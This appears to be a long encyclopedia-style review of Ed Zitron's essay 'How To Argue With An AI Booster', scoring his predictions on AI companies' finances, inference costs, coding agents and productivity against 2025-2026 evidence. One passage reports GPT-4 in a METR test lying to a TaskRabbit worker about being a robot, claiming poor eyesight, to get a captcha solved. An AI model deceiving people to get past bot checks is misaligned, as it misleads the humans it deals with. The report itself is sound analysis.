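# Ed Zitron's "How To Argue With An AI Booster" and how its forecasts have fared

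## The essay and the forecasts it contains

"How To Argue With An AI Booster" is an essay of about 16,000 words by Ed Zitron, an English technology critic who lives in the United States. He published it in late August 2025 in his newsletter, Where's Your Ed At, as a manual for answering common arguments for generative AI, which is software that produces text, images, code or video from a prompt. Most of the essay concerns large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind ChatGPT and Claude, which companies train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Zitron thinks LLMs do too little and cost too much to justify the money going into them. He also makes many predictions about what AI companies and their products would never manage, which can now be checked against more than a year of events.

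Zitron came to the subject from public relations. He wrote about video games in Britain for some years, then moved into PR and founded an agency, EZPR, in 2013. *Scientific American* introduced him as EZPR's chief executive when he wrote *OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* for the magazine. He started his newsletter in 2020, and in 2023 the podcast network Cool Zone Media invited him to make a show, *Better Offline*. Molloy (2025), in *The Man Calling Bullshit on the AI Boom*, reported that the newsletter began with 300 readers and that Zitron still ran a PR firm alongside it.

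The guide went out to 72,000 subscribers. By January 2026 the newsletter had more than 80,000, according to a *Guardian* interview republished by the Center for Genetics and Society. That August, Zitron (2026) put the number near 115,000 in *The AI Hater's Manifesto* and wrote that the paid newsletter and the podcast were now his business. The Carnegie Endowment's notes to a podcast episode, Bateman and Zitron's *AI's Biggest Skeptic Sees a Bubble* (2025), describe him as one of the first people to call AI a bubble. So he now earns his living largely from scepticism. This matters because he tells readers in the guide to ask anyone who accuses him of writing for attention how they think he makes money from it. His financial stake does not make his arguments wrong, and the executives he criticises have far larger stakes.

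Two pieces of news prompted the essay. The *New York Times* had reported that Meta was restructuring its AI department for the fourth time and might shrink it, and an MIT report that 95% of organisations were getting no return on generative AI had alarmed investors. Zitron also had an older grievance against the journalist Casey Newton, who had said on a podcast that views like Zitron's on the cost of AI came from someone who did not know what he was talking about. In the essay, Zitron uses the same words about Newton.

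### How the guide works

Zitron uses "AI booster" to mean someone who champions generative AI out of allegiance, as a fan supports a sports team, rather than from experience working with it. He names Newton and Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist and Newton's co-host, as leading examples. He exempts Simon Willison and Max Woolf, who work with LLMs daily and, he writes, feel no need to talk down to people who don't.

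The body of the guide consists of about thirty "quips", things a booster is likely to say, and Zitron follows most of them with a rebuttal or questions for the speaker. If someone says that AI is getting exponentially more powerful, Zitron suggests asking what "powerful" means, how a benchmark score applies to real work and which new products have resulted. If someone brings up an OpenAI model's gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad, he suggests asking why the company has not released that model. He answers other quips with figures. He objects, for instance, that annualized revenue, which is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, doesn't account for customers who leave and lets a company announce $200 million instead of $16.6 million a month.

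Zitron makes a serious case beneath the insults. Nobody can check today what AI will do, so he tells readers to stop a speaker at the word "will" and ask what it can do now. He also mocks Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who once professed confidence that his company knew how to build artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking) but by August 2025 was calling it "not a super useful term". Zitron is right to press this point, because a goal that its promoter can drop when it becomes awkward is a poor basis for an investment argument.

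He also thinks critics face a heavier burden of proof than optimists. A sceptic must answer every counterexample, however small, while an optimist can take *AI 2027* seriously and nobody objects. (*AI 2027* is a scenario by five authors in which AI systems learn to improve themselves; Zitron calls it fan fiction.) He sees the argument that these are "early days" as more special treatment. The research paper behind today's LLMs dates from 2017 and ChatGPT from November 2022. By mid-June 2025, 34% of American adults had used ChatGPT, and AI companies had taken nearly a third of the world's venture funding in 2024. These figures show that the technology did not lack money or attention. But "early" can also mean that the models were still changing quickly, which the figures don't measure, and much of the disagreement between Zitron and his opponents is about that.

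His third argument is that popularity does not prove usefulness. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users when he wrote, but OpenAI had not defined an active user, and Zitron estimated that at most about 3.5% of them paid. He suspects that hype and pressure from bosses brought many of the rest. Half a million of OpenAI's five million "business customers" also came from a single deal with California State University, at around $2.50 a month each. This is a reasonable caution about a headline number, but a weaker argument that people get little from the product. Publicity can more easily explain why someone tries a free tool than why they keep using it. Zitron also dismisses brainstorming, search and research as uses, and holds that one person's good experience proves nothing, so it is hard to see what user testimony could satisfy him.

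The guide's longest example is about how the hype began. In March 2023 Roose reported that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, had hired a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a captcha, a puzzle websites use to block bots, and had lied to the worker about being a robot. Zitron followed the citation to an account by METR, a group that tests AI models. He found that a researcher had stood in for the browser, copying the model's text into the chat, and had given the model a hint when it got stuck. Roose's readers would have imagined a much more independent machine. But Zitron's evidence doesn't support his suggestion that the researchers were prompting the model on what to say. In the account he quotes, the model came up with the excuse it gave the worker, that it had poor eyesight.

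### The two earlier essays

Much of the guide restates work that Zitron had already published. The comparison with Uber, which lost some $25 billion before it turned a profit, goes back to July 2024 and to Zitron's *How Does OpenAI Survive?*. Drawing on reports that OpenAI might lose $5 billion that year, he hypothesised that the company could last longer than two years only if it met five conditions:

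- manage its relationship with Microsoft, at once its lifeline and its competitor;
- raise more money than any startup ever had, and go on doing so;
- find a breakthrough that cut the cost of building and running its models "by a factor of thousands of percent";
- find another that gave the models uses which no AI researcher then thought possible;
- have those uses create new jobs and fully automate old ones, on a scale that would justify the spending.

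Zitron wrote that, if he had to choose a number, OpenAI would need to raise $20 billion in two years just to keep going, and another $20 billion to get any further. He expected it to complete one more enormous funding round but thought several very unlikely. He did not predict with certainty that OpenAI would collapse. He hoped he was wrong and asked readers to point out errors in his arithmetic. He granted that LLMs were useful for summaries and for searching large sets of data, though not essential to anyone.

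A year later Zitron hedged much less. *The Hater's Guide To The AI Bubble* (Zitron, 2025), published on 21 July 2025, called the whole AI trade "deeply unstable" and identified Nvidia as its weak point. Nvidia designs most of the GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models. Five companies supplied 42% of its revenue: Meta, Tesla, and the hyperscalers (operators of the largest cloud data centres) Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent Alphabet. Zitron calculated that by the end of 2025 the five would have spent over $560 billion in two years on lasting assets (capital expenditure, or capex), mostly data centres and chips, for about $35 billion in AI revenue and no profit. He argued that the wider stock market would suffer if any one of them cut its orders significantly, though he did not expect any of them to go under.

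The same essay also dismissed AI agents, which are models that choose and carry out a series of steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor. He wrote that they did not work and never would. The August guide repeats this claim and the July essay's answer to people who compare AI with Amazon's cloud business, another large investment that took time to pay off.

### The statements that can be checked

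The table below lists the guide's main statements that evidence can bear on, and leaves out abuse and opinion. A few of them depend on technical terms. Models read and write in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, and providers bill by the token. Inference is running a trained model to produce an output. Reasoning models write out many intermediate tokens before they answer, which improves the results but uses more computing power. Vibe coding means making software by describing it to a model, without reading or understanding the code.

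| Kind | What Zitron wrote in August 2025 | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Agents are "not going to" replace coders, because a probabilistic model is a bad means of taking precise actions | Whether employers use agents in place of programmers |
| Prediction | Vibe coding "will not work" | A functional, secure and useful app by someone who cannot code |
| Prediction | AI will not do scientific research | Research results that came from models |
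| Prediction | LLMs will never re-evaluate things and learn as people do | A model that goes on learning from its work |
| Prediction | Nobody will build the self-teaching agent of *AI 2027* | AI that improves AI with little human help |
| Prediction | Model makers "are out of ideas" beyond burning more tokens | Gains that come from another source |
| Prediction | The LLM era is "nearing the end" | Whether progress, sales and investment continue |
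| Prediction | GPUs will sit in warehouses waiting for a use | Demand for the chips, old ones included |
| Prediction | The share of ChatGPT users who pay will not change soon | OpenAI's subscriber and user counts |
| Claim about 2025 | The cost of inference has gone up | Cost per token and cost per finished task |
| Claim about 2025 | No AI company makes a profit | Company accounts |
| Claim about 2025 | Agents "don't work at all" | Success rates on real tasks |
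| Claim about 2025 | AI is not replacing workers at scale, young coders included | Employment data |
| Claim about 2025 | Coding tools do not make engineers faster | Timed comparisons |
| Claim about 2025 | Finished data centres create few jobs | Local employment figures |
| Doubt | How will OpenAI reach its projected $12.7 billion in revenue for 2025? | OpenAI's revenue for the year |
| Doubt | How could the new data centre in Abilene, Texas, make OpenAI profitable? | OpenAI's results after it opens |
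| Doubt | Would cheaper GPUs let people do anything new? | What buyers do with cheap chips |

The three kinds call for different treatment. A claim about 2025 was true or false on the day Zitron made it, whatever happened afterwards. His doubts commit him to very little, although he makes clear which answers he expects. He adds "I don't buy it!" about OpenAI's continued growth. He says "maybe" to whether inference could become cheaper, then says that costs are not heading that way.

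The predictions are the boldest part of the guide and also the hardest to score, because they depend on a few vague words. To "replace" coders could mean writing most of their code or making them redundant, and Zitron insists that software engineering is more than writing code. He defines replacing workers "at scale" as replacing millions, and concedes that translators, copy-editors and art directors on contract have already been badly hurt. The prediction about research could refer to a model working alone or to one that a scientist directs. Anyone scoring the predictions fairly has to choose a reading before looking at the results, as the software engineer Dan Luu found when he audited them in 2026 in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*.

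Zitron advises readers to make a booster commit to a date and then hold them to it. He says he is "not making any wild claims" about when the bubble will burst, and few of his own predictions have deadlines. This difference may be defensible, since a company asking for hundreds of billions of dollars owes its backers a timetable in a way that a critic does not. But without deadlines, his forecasts can go for years without being proven wrong. The July 2024 essay took more risk, because its figures of two years and $20 billion can be checked.

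### The quarrel over its manner

Audrey Watters, a critic of educational technology, shared the guide's distaste for AI hype and agreed that boosterism was more about allegiance than about what AI can do. In *The Booster Shot*, she wrote that she therefore saw no point in arguing with boosters, which she likened to arguing with addicts or cultists. She allowed that the guide might help people who enjoy a fight on social media. But most people are not true believers, she wrote, and polls find them uneasy about AI. She would rather work on protecting them and asking why the boosters' promises appeal to workers, or to parents who dislike the way schools sort and rank their children.

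Mark Carrigan, who writes about AI in universities, admired Watters's work but disliked that sentence about addicts. In *The ugly pathologisation of 'AI boosters'* (23 September 2025), he sympathised with parts of Zitron's essay and acknowledged that Zitron had a specific group in mind. But he feared that "booster" could come to mean anyone who uses LLMs willingly or does not share the whole critique. He also thought parts of the guide resembled YouTube videos that promise to destroy an opponent.

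His worry has some basis in the text. Zitron defines a booster narrowly, but his signs for recognising one include saying that AI has replaced search for them or that it helps with brainstorming, which ordinary users also say. He addresses one heading to a "booster (or well-meaning person)", and near the end he accepts that plenty of well-intentioned people repeat the same arguments.

On 7 September Willison (2025), one of the two men Zitron had exempted, quoted the technology writer Anil Dash on whether scorn persuades anybody. Dash, who did not mention Zitron, accepted the substance of nearly every common critique of AI, but observed that competing to phrase those critiques as scathingly as possible had done nothing to slow AI's adoption.

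The journalist Kelsey Piper criticized Zitron's method in a passage from the magazine *The Argument*, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Ed Zitron Is Not an A.I. Skeptic*. Zitron doubts that AI has uses, that the uses have economic value, that the revenue is real, that the data centres will be built and that the market could support them if they were. Piper thinks that anyone who follows him ends up with too many impossibilities to sort by plausibility. The guide is open to that objection, because Zitron usually sounds just as certain when his evidence is weak as when it is strong. For example, after conceding that outsiders have no real insight into what it costs to run the models, he calls it "purely false" to deny that the cost of inference has risen.

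## Whether AI companies can earn more than they spend

Every answer from ChatGPT or Claude costs its maker money for chips and electricity, and these costs add up over a model's life. *OpenAI Faces $20 Billion Annualized Revenue Gap* (Blake, 2026) cites a Barclays estimate that running GPT-4 until the end of 2024 cost $2.3 billion, about 15 times as much as training it. So it matters a great deal whether inference, the process of running a model to produce answers, is getting cheaper. Casey Newton made his jibe about people who don't know what they are talking about while discussing this question. A podcast host had asked him whether DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had trained a strong model cheaply, undercut Sam Altman's claim to need billions of dollars. Newton thought it didn't, because the whole industry kept finding small innovations that cut the cost of inference, and DeepSeek's progress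 was in line with what people expected. Zitron replied in the guide that the cost of inference had gone up.

### What "the cost of inference" means

Both men had a point, because the phrase can refer to what a provider spends to process a token, what a customer pays for a fixed level of ability, or the customer's bill for a whole task. The bill can rise even as tokens get much cheaper. Suppose a model costs $10 per million tokens and uses 10,000 of them to fix a bug, which comes to 10 cents. A year later, a reasoning model costs $2 per million tokens but uses 100,000 of them to fix the same bug, which comes to 20 cents.

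Newton was right that the price of a fixed level of ability has fallen. Stanford's AI Index, which Blake also cites, found that the price per token of a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Zitron objected that such comparisons ignored how many tokens people now use.

Zitron's own evidence was about the cost of whole tasks. Ewa Szyszka, writing for the coding tool Kilocode, had estimated that applications' inference bills grew about tenfold in two years, because the best models still cost the same per token and applications used far more tokens. Zitron also cited a test in which Grok 4, a reasoning model from Elon Musk's xAI, used 603 tokens to produce two words. This was good evidence that heavy users were paying more in 2025, but weaker evidence that prices had risen. An assistant that rewrites several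 files does more work than one that completes a line, so customers may have been getting more for the larger bill.

Neither man could see what providers themselves were spending, as Zitron conceded. He warned against guessing it from prices, noting that OpenAI cut the price of its o3 model almost immediately after Anthropic released a rival, Claude Opus 4. His warning still applies, because investor research in PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) puts the lowest prices on the market below the cost of serving customers.

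Company accounts are better evidence, and Zitron supplied some of it. In June 2026 he obtained OpenAI's audited figures and published them as *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. OpenAI's "cost of revenue", most of which it paid to Microsoft, rose from $2.65 billion in 2024 to $7.5 billion in 2025. Revenue rose faster, so the cost of serving customers fell from 72 cents of each dollar of revenue to 57 cents, which raised the gross margin from 28% to 43%.

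Anthropic's margin is wider. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated its gross margin on inference at 85%, as 许 reported in *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书* for a Chinese financial news site. It also estimated that Anthropic's inference revenue per megawatt of computing had risen in a year from about $16 million to more than $60 million. That increase could come from cheaper serving, customers paying more for better models, or both, so it doesn't show what a token costs to serve. The 85% margin also excludes training and salaries. But a business that keeps 85 cents of each dollar after running its models is very different from the one Zitron described, in which every improvement came from using more tokens and inference "sure isn't trending" cheaper. Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* draws the same lesson in its headline.

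Zitron also thought price cuts had mostly stopped. Anthropic has since told investors that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts took about $600 million off its revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

### Uber and Amazon Web Services

Zitron responded to the Uber comparison by claiming that OpenAI and Anthropic had each burned "more than four times as much" since the start of 2024 as the $25 billion that Uber lost. He calculated OpenAI's total, about $82 billion, by adding 30% of Microsoft's capital expenditure for 2024 and 2025 to the $41.4 billion OpenAI had raised. He calculated Anthropic's, about $77 billion, by adding 30% of Amazon's capital expenditure over the same period to the money Anthropic had raised. These totals are about three times Uber's losses. In the same passage,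 he puts the multiple at "at least ten".

The totals are too high. The 30% is a guess, and part of the 2025 spending had not happened yet. Microsoft and Amazon still own the data centres and can rent them to someone else. The totals also include some of the computing twice, because OpenAI uses money it raises to pay Microsoft for computing ($17.2 billion in 2025). The worst mistake is to count money raised as money used up. By October 2026 Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026). It had used up about $10 billion, less than half of what Uber lost, but Zitron's method would count all $141 billion.

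The comparison works better for OpenAI. Its operating losses for 2024 and 2025 total $29.7 billion, already more than Uber's losses. *The Information* reported a forecast that OpenAI would burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, according to *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). Blake cites company projections, first reported by the *Financial Times*, of a total outflow of about $278 billion from 2026 to 2030, or eleven times Uber's losses. Zitron exaggerated what OpenAI had spent by August 2025, but he was right that it would need far more money than Uber did.

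He also argued that Uber and AI companies spend for different reasons. Uber subsidised fares and recruited drivers to expand a service that already worked, and it spent only about $2.2 billion on lasting assets from 2019 to 2024. AI companies spend to make the product itself good enough. This seems right, and it is a good reason not to treat Uber's eventual profit as evidence about OpenAI. Uber could raise its fares, but if OpenAI cut its research and development budget, which was $19.2 billion in 2025 and exceeded its revenue, its rivals would soon have better models.

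Zitron rejects the comparison with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, on similar grounds. By his account, AWS cost about a tenth as much as the AI boom, met existing demand and broke even in three years. To match that pace from ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, OpenAI would have had to break even by November 2025, but it lost $20.9 billion on its operations that year. His point about demand has held up less well. Blake cites an estimate by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, that businesses' spending on generative AI rose from $11.5 billion in 2024 to $37 billion in 2025.

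### OpenAI's revenue

In the guide, Zitron questioned whether OpenAI could reach its projected 2025 revenue of $12.7 billion, and whether it would be making $1.5 billion a month by the end of the year. He calculated the monthly figure himself, from an estimate that OpenAI had taken in $5.26 billion by the end of July. That left $7.44 billion for the remaining five months, or just under $1.5 billion a month. His doubt was reasonable, because OpenAI had only just announced its first month above $1 billion.

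OpenAI beat the projection, so Zitron was wrong on this point. Its revenue for the year was $13.07 billion, and if Zitron's estimate of revenue through July was right, it averaged about $1.56 billion a month after that. The annual figure comes from accounts that Zitron himself published and the *Financial Times* independently checked, according to *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public* (Tolomia, 2026).

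He led that story with OpenAI's net loss of $38.5 billion, nearly eight times its loss for 2024. But a $41.55 billion accounting charge, linked to OpenAI's conversion from a non-profit, greatly increased that figure and has little to do with selling AI. The operating loss is a better guide to the business. It grew from $8.8 billion to $20.9 billion while revenue grew three and a half times, so OpenAI lost $1.60 for every dollar of revenue, down from $2.37.

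No accounts have been published for 2026, so the only figures are leaks and annualized revenue. Zitron was right to distrust annualized revenue, and companies calculate it more loosely than by multiplying one month's revenue by twelve. Forlini explains that they may start from a quarter or even a single day, and OpenAI would not tell her how it calculates its figure. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) describes a mixture of income from current subscriptions and a projection of customers' usage over the year. Companies also disagree about what to include: Anthropic counts sales made through Amazon's and Google's clouds, while OpenAI leaves out its cloud partners' sales.

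Annualized revenue can still be roughly right. Before Anthropic published its accounts, an analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* converted the company's annualized revenue of $65 billion into $5.4 billion a month. Its third-quarter revenue turned out to average about $5.7 billion a month.

A scare in October over OpenAI's revenue seems to have come from differences in counting. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had told investors its annualized revenue was approaching $50 billion at the end of September, when earlier press reports had put it near $70 billion. Blake attributes most of the $20 billion gap to how cloud sales were counted. Falling short of a figure in the press also doesn't show that OpenAI missed its own target.

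By December there was evidence that OpenAI had missed its own target too. The *Wall Street Journal*, citing anonymous sources, reported that annualized revenue at the end of November was about $50 billion, unchanged from two months before and some 20% below what the company had expected internally, which implies a shortfall of around $12 billion. Forlini and Landymore both relay the explanation that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6.2, had been poorly received, and Landymore adds that customers had not increased their spending.

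This is close to what Zitron expected when he argued that OpenAI's growth would slow because its products were about as good as everyone else's and cost about the same. But it is too early to conclude that its growth has ended. $50 billion is about four times the annualized revenue OpenAI had when he wrote, and the two flat months followed a quarter of 50% growth. OpenAI also told Forlini that its annualized revenue from businesses had doubled in the third quarter.

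OpenAI has enough money to keep operating at a loss for a while. A person familiar with its finances told *Fortune* that it had $130 billion on its balance sheet, which would last a little under three years at the 2026 rate of spending. That rate may not hold, since Landymore puts its operating loss for the latest quarter at $13.5 billion. In his July 2024 essay, Zitron wrote that OpenAI would have to keep raising money on a record scale to survive. It did so for two years, but Forlini reports that it is now struggling to complete a $20 billion round even after lowering its target valuation.

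### Anthropic's accounts

Zitron also estimated Anthropic's revenue for 2025 at $3.6 billion and suggested that something was wrong with the company's public claims. In a passage that Luu quotes, the journalist Timothy B. Lee describes date errors he found in Zitron's spreadsheet. Zitron had left out the first ten days of February and counted the first ten days of March twice. He had also treated the two months from 21 August to 21 October as one, and then skipped the rest of October. Anthropic was growing so fast that the missing autumn weeks affected the total much more than the extra days in March. Luu adds that the company's numbers are consistent once these errors are fixed.

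The actual figure was $4.6 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026), so Zitron's estimate was more than a fifth too low. The actual figure comes from the prospectus, or S-1, that Anthropic filed in October 2026 before listing its shares. The table compares operating results, which are revenue minus running costs. These costs include research and training new models.

| Company and period | Revenue ($bn) | Operating result ($bn) | Operating margin |
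|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 3.7 | −8.8 | −237% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 13.1 | −20.9 | −160% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | 1.2 | −2.1 | about −180% |
| Anthropic, first quarter of 2026 | 4.7 | −1.7 | about −35% |
| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | 11.6 | +1.0 | +8% |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | 17.0 | −0.6 | −3% |

Anthropic's net loss looks far worse, at $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that $72.4 billion of it came from notes that convert into shares. The notes gain value when the company does, and accountants record the increase as a loss although no cash leaves the business.

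Before the public filing, the technology writer Gruber (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy* that anyone who believed Anthropic was profitable was crazy. He linked to a post in which Zitron called the company's claims a "profitability swindle", and Gruber predicted that Anthropic would never make such claims in writing. A month later, Anthropic reported an operating profit of $974 million for the second quarter in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Mowshowitz concluded that "Anthropic is profitable". That also went too far, because Anthropic had an operating loss in the next quarter and lost about $1.3 billion on its operations over the first nine months of 2026.

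Anthropic attributed its third-quarter loss mainly to short contracts for computing power, which cost much more than its long-term deals, and to about $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching its employees' donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit. Its preferred "adjusted" margin was 15% for the quarter, but this also leaves out the shares it gives to staff, which are a real cost to its other shareholders.

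Anthropic's improvement over a longer period is harder to dismiss. In early 2025 it took in about 40 cents for every dollar it spent on computing, including training, and by the second quarter of 2026 it took in $2.08. The research firm Sacra reports that the figure then fell to $1.72, and that operations brought in $6.6 billion in cash over the first nine months of the year. Tully (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that the number of customers spending more than $100,000 a year rose from 950 in September 2025 to 11,900. But five customers supply about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, and nearly half of the total passes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell competing models.

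In the guide, Zitron answered the claim that AI companies would turn a profit when the time came by asking, "Why not one?" He was right that none was profitable in 2025, at least among companies that mainly sell AI models. Alphabet develops leading models and made $80 billion in operating profit in the first half of 2026, by Luu's figures, but that covers its whole business and doesn't show whether the models pay for themselves. Since 2025, Anthropic has had one quarter of operating profit, but neither it nor OpenAI has had a profitable year. Anthropic warns investors to expect further losses, and it has committed to buying hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computing, much of it under contracts it cannot cancel.

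### The share of ChatGPT users who pay

Zitron predicted that OpenAI's "stinky conversion rate", the share of ChatGPT's weekly users who pay, would not change any time soon. He calculated it as 3.5% by adding 20 million subscribers to five million business customers and dividing by 700 million weekly users. Subscribers alone made up 2.9%. According to Blake, ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by late September 2026 and, at OpenAI's most recent count, 50 million paying subscribers, or about 4.2% of users. It is unclear whether the 50 million includes business customers, so the rise may be from 3.5% or from 2.9%.

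On either reading, roughly 96% of users still pay nothing, so the prediction has more or less held, but it has mattered less than Zitron thought. The number of subscribers grew 2.5-fold. Much of that came from weekly users, whose number grew about 1.7-fold, and the rest from a higher paying share or a change in whom OpenAI counts. Since February 2026, OpenAI has also earned money by showing ads to non-subscribers and to customers on its cheap Go plan. Documents leaked in 2025 projected $1 billion from free users in 2026 and nearly $25 billion by 2029. Even the 2029 figure is only a little over half of the cash OpenAI expects to burn in 2026.

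## Whether AI agents and coding tools work

How much customers will pay for AI depends partly on how much of their work it can do. In his August 2025 guide in Where's Your Ed At, Zitron wrote that agents "don't work at all". He complained that people now used "agent" to mean software that could do an entire job. He argued that agents would never replace programmers, partly because "probabilistic models are a horrible means of taking precise actions".

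Zitron was right that LLMs are probabilistic. A model assigns a probability to each possible next token and usually picks one of the more likely ones, so the same request can produce different answers, some of them wrong. Errors also add up over a long job. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete 20 steps without a mistake only about 36% of the time.

Thomas Ptacek, a developer at the cloud company Fly.io, had already made the best-known case for coding agents in "My AI Skeptic Friends Are All Nuts", published in June 2025. In passages quoted by Willison (2025), he argued that programmers had always been responsible for the code they accept, whoever wrote it, and that reading other people's code was part of the job. According to a summary on Plushcap, his agents also test the code they write, compile it and check it for common faults.

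This matters because the model receives the results and can try again. sysdesign-wiki, drawing on another Fly.io post, explains that a compiler will identify a function the model has invented, and that a failed test is clear evidence of a mistake. If tests caught every error and the agent had three independent tries at each step, the 36% in the example would rise to more than 99%. The true gain is smaller because real tests miss some errors and a model may repeat its mistake. Fly.io called the method only "semi-effective" against hallucination, and Zitron was right to question Ptacek's claim that hallucination was more or less a solved problem for programmers. But an unreliable model can still be part of a reliable process, so Zitron's argument is weak wherever good checks exist.

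Zitron referred his readers to Nik Suresh's Ludicity essay *Contra Ptacek's Terrible Article On AI*, a rebuttal. Suresh asked why enthusiasts had sounded just as confident six months earlier, when they were using tools that Ptacek now told people to disregard. He quoted an acquaintance whose agent had spent five hours failing to fix some tests. These are good objections to the view of Ptacek's friend that colleagues without AI were "standing still". But Suresh also thought AI would help with a fair number of tedious problems, and he sometimes used ChatGPT to find his own errors. He was arguing against exaggeration, and his essay doesn't support the claim that agents don't work at all.

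### Salesforce's test of office agents

Zitron's main statistic was that agents succeed on 58% of "single-step tasks" and 35% of "multi-step tasks". It comes from *CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Salesforce, which sells customer-management software. The benchmark tested nine models on 19 kinds of task, such as sending a customer's complaint to the right team or spotting an invalid combination of products in a quote. The tasks used invented records from two simulated companies, one selling to businesses and the other to consumers.

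Zitron's labels, which he took from *The Register*, are wrong. Huang and colleagues compared single-turn and multi-turn conversations. In a single-turn test, the agent gets one request and may take many steps, including several database searches, before it answers. In a multi-turn test, another model plays a user who reveals the details bit by bit, and the agent has to ask for them. The researchers examined 20 failures by the best model and found that in nine it had not obtained all the information it needed. The lower multi-turn score therefore mostly reflects the difficulty of asking the right questions, and it doesn't measure how much worse agents do as tasks get longer.

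The two percentages also come from different simulated companies, as the results for the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, make clear:

| Skill | Single-turn, business / consumer | Multi-turn, business / consumer |
|---|---|---|
| Following a set workflow | 83% / 90% | 55% / 40% |
| Searching and calculating from a database | 58% / 65% | 38% / 36% |
| Checking company policy | 41% / 42% | 27% / 26% |
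| Finding answers in text | 35% / 36% | 21% / 20% |
| Average | 54% / 58% | 35% / 30% |

Even with the right labels, these results are poor, and most of the other models did much worse. The agents also almost never refused requests for confidential information. Telling Gemini to refuse raised its refusal rate from 0.4% to 24%, but it then completed fewer ordinary tasks. A company would have been unwise to let these agents deal with customers unsupervised. But a model that completes more than 80% of routine workflows works in some settings, which Zitron did not acknowledge.

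### Whether programmers work faster

Zitron also doubted that coding tools made engineers faster and cited a trial by METR, which also ran the TaskRabbit test. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, in which 16 developers did 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers decided at random whether AI was allowed for each task. Developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster.

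Zitron described the result accurately, but the trial was small and the developers knew their projects unusually well. METR (2025) later wrote that "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" was a much more robust conclusion than "AI slows down developers".

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18% for ten developers who had returned from the first trial and by 4% for the new recruits. Both estimates are uncertain enough to include a slowdown, ranging from 38% faster to 9% slower for the returning developers and from 15% faster to 9% slower for the new recruits.

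But METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks because they feared having to do them without AI. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, so they struggled to report how long a task had taken.

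In May 2026, technical workers told METR (2026) that AI had doubled the value of their work that March, compared with a 1.3-fold increase a year earlier. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered METR's first trial, in which participants misjudged even whether AI was helping. In 2025, Zitron had reasonable evidence for his doubts about AI coding tools when experienced engineers used them on familiar code. He is probably wrong about the tools of 2026, but nobody has reliably measured by how much.

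### What agents do in late 2026

The strongest models now regularly complete programming jobs that would take a skilled engineer a full day or more. Epoch AI, a research group, examined the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It found that on a small but growing share of days, an individual contributor produced work that would take an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. Epoch used AI models to estimate the hours, so the figures are rough.

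Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September, according to the company's October 2026 filing (Infobae, 2026, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*). Each engineer was contributing more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. At Amazon, a large group of agents wrote an official emulator that lets developers test software against a local copy of Amazon's cloud services. Willison (2026) counts 29,684 saved changes in the project's first three weeks.

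More code doesn't necessarily mean more useful software. O'Reilly's *Coding Was Never a Bottleneck* reports that only 70.8% of builds, the automated runs that assemble and test a program, now succeed, a five-year low. Boris Cherny of Anthropic, quoted by Willison (2026), thinks code written by Claude should meet a higher standard than human code. He lists the tests, automated reviews and security checks Anthropic uses, and warns that without them the code can become hard to maintain. Luu is more optimistic in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*. He has seen a workflow with heavy testing and no human review produce better software than any review-based workflow he knows of.

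Zitron predicted that agents would not replace coders. At Anthropic, agents now write most of the code, while engineers increasingly direct and review the work. His prediction was wrong if "replace" means doing most of the coding, but it has held so far if it means making coders redundant.

Agents are less dependable in other office work. *GDP.xlsx* (2026) tests models on professional spreadsheets. The best model, Gemini 4 Argon, succeeded in 38.3% of attempts, and the median score among 20 model configurations was 19.3%. But Gemini 4 Argon scored 28 points higher than the earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the results are improving quickly.

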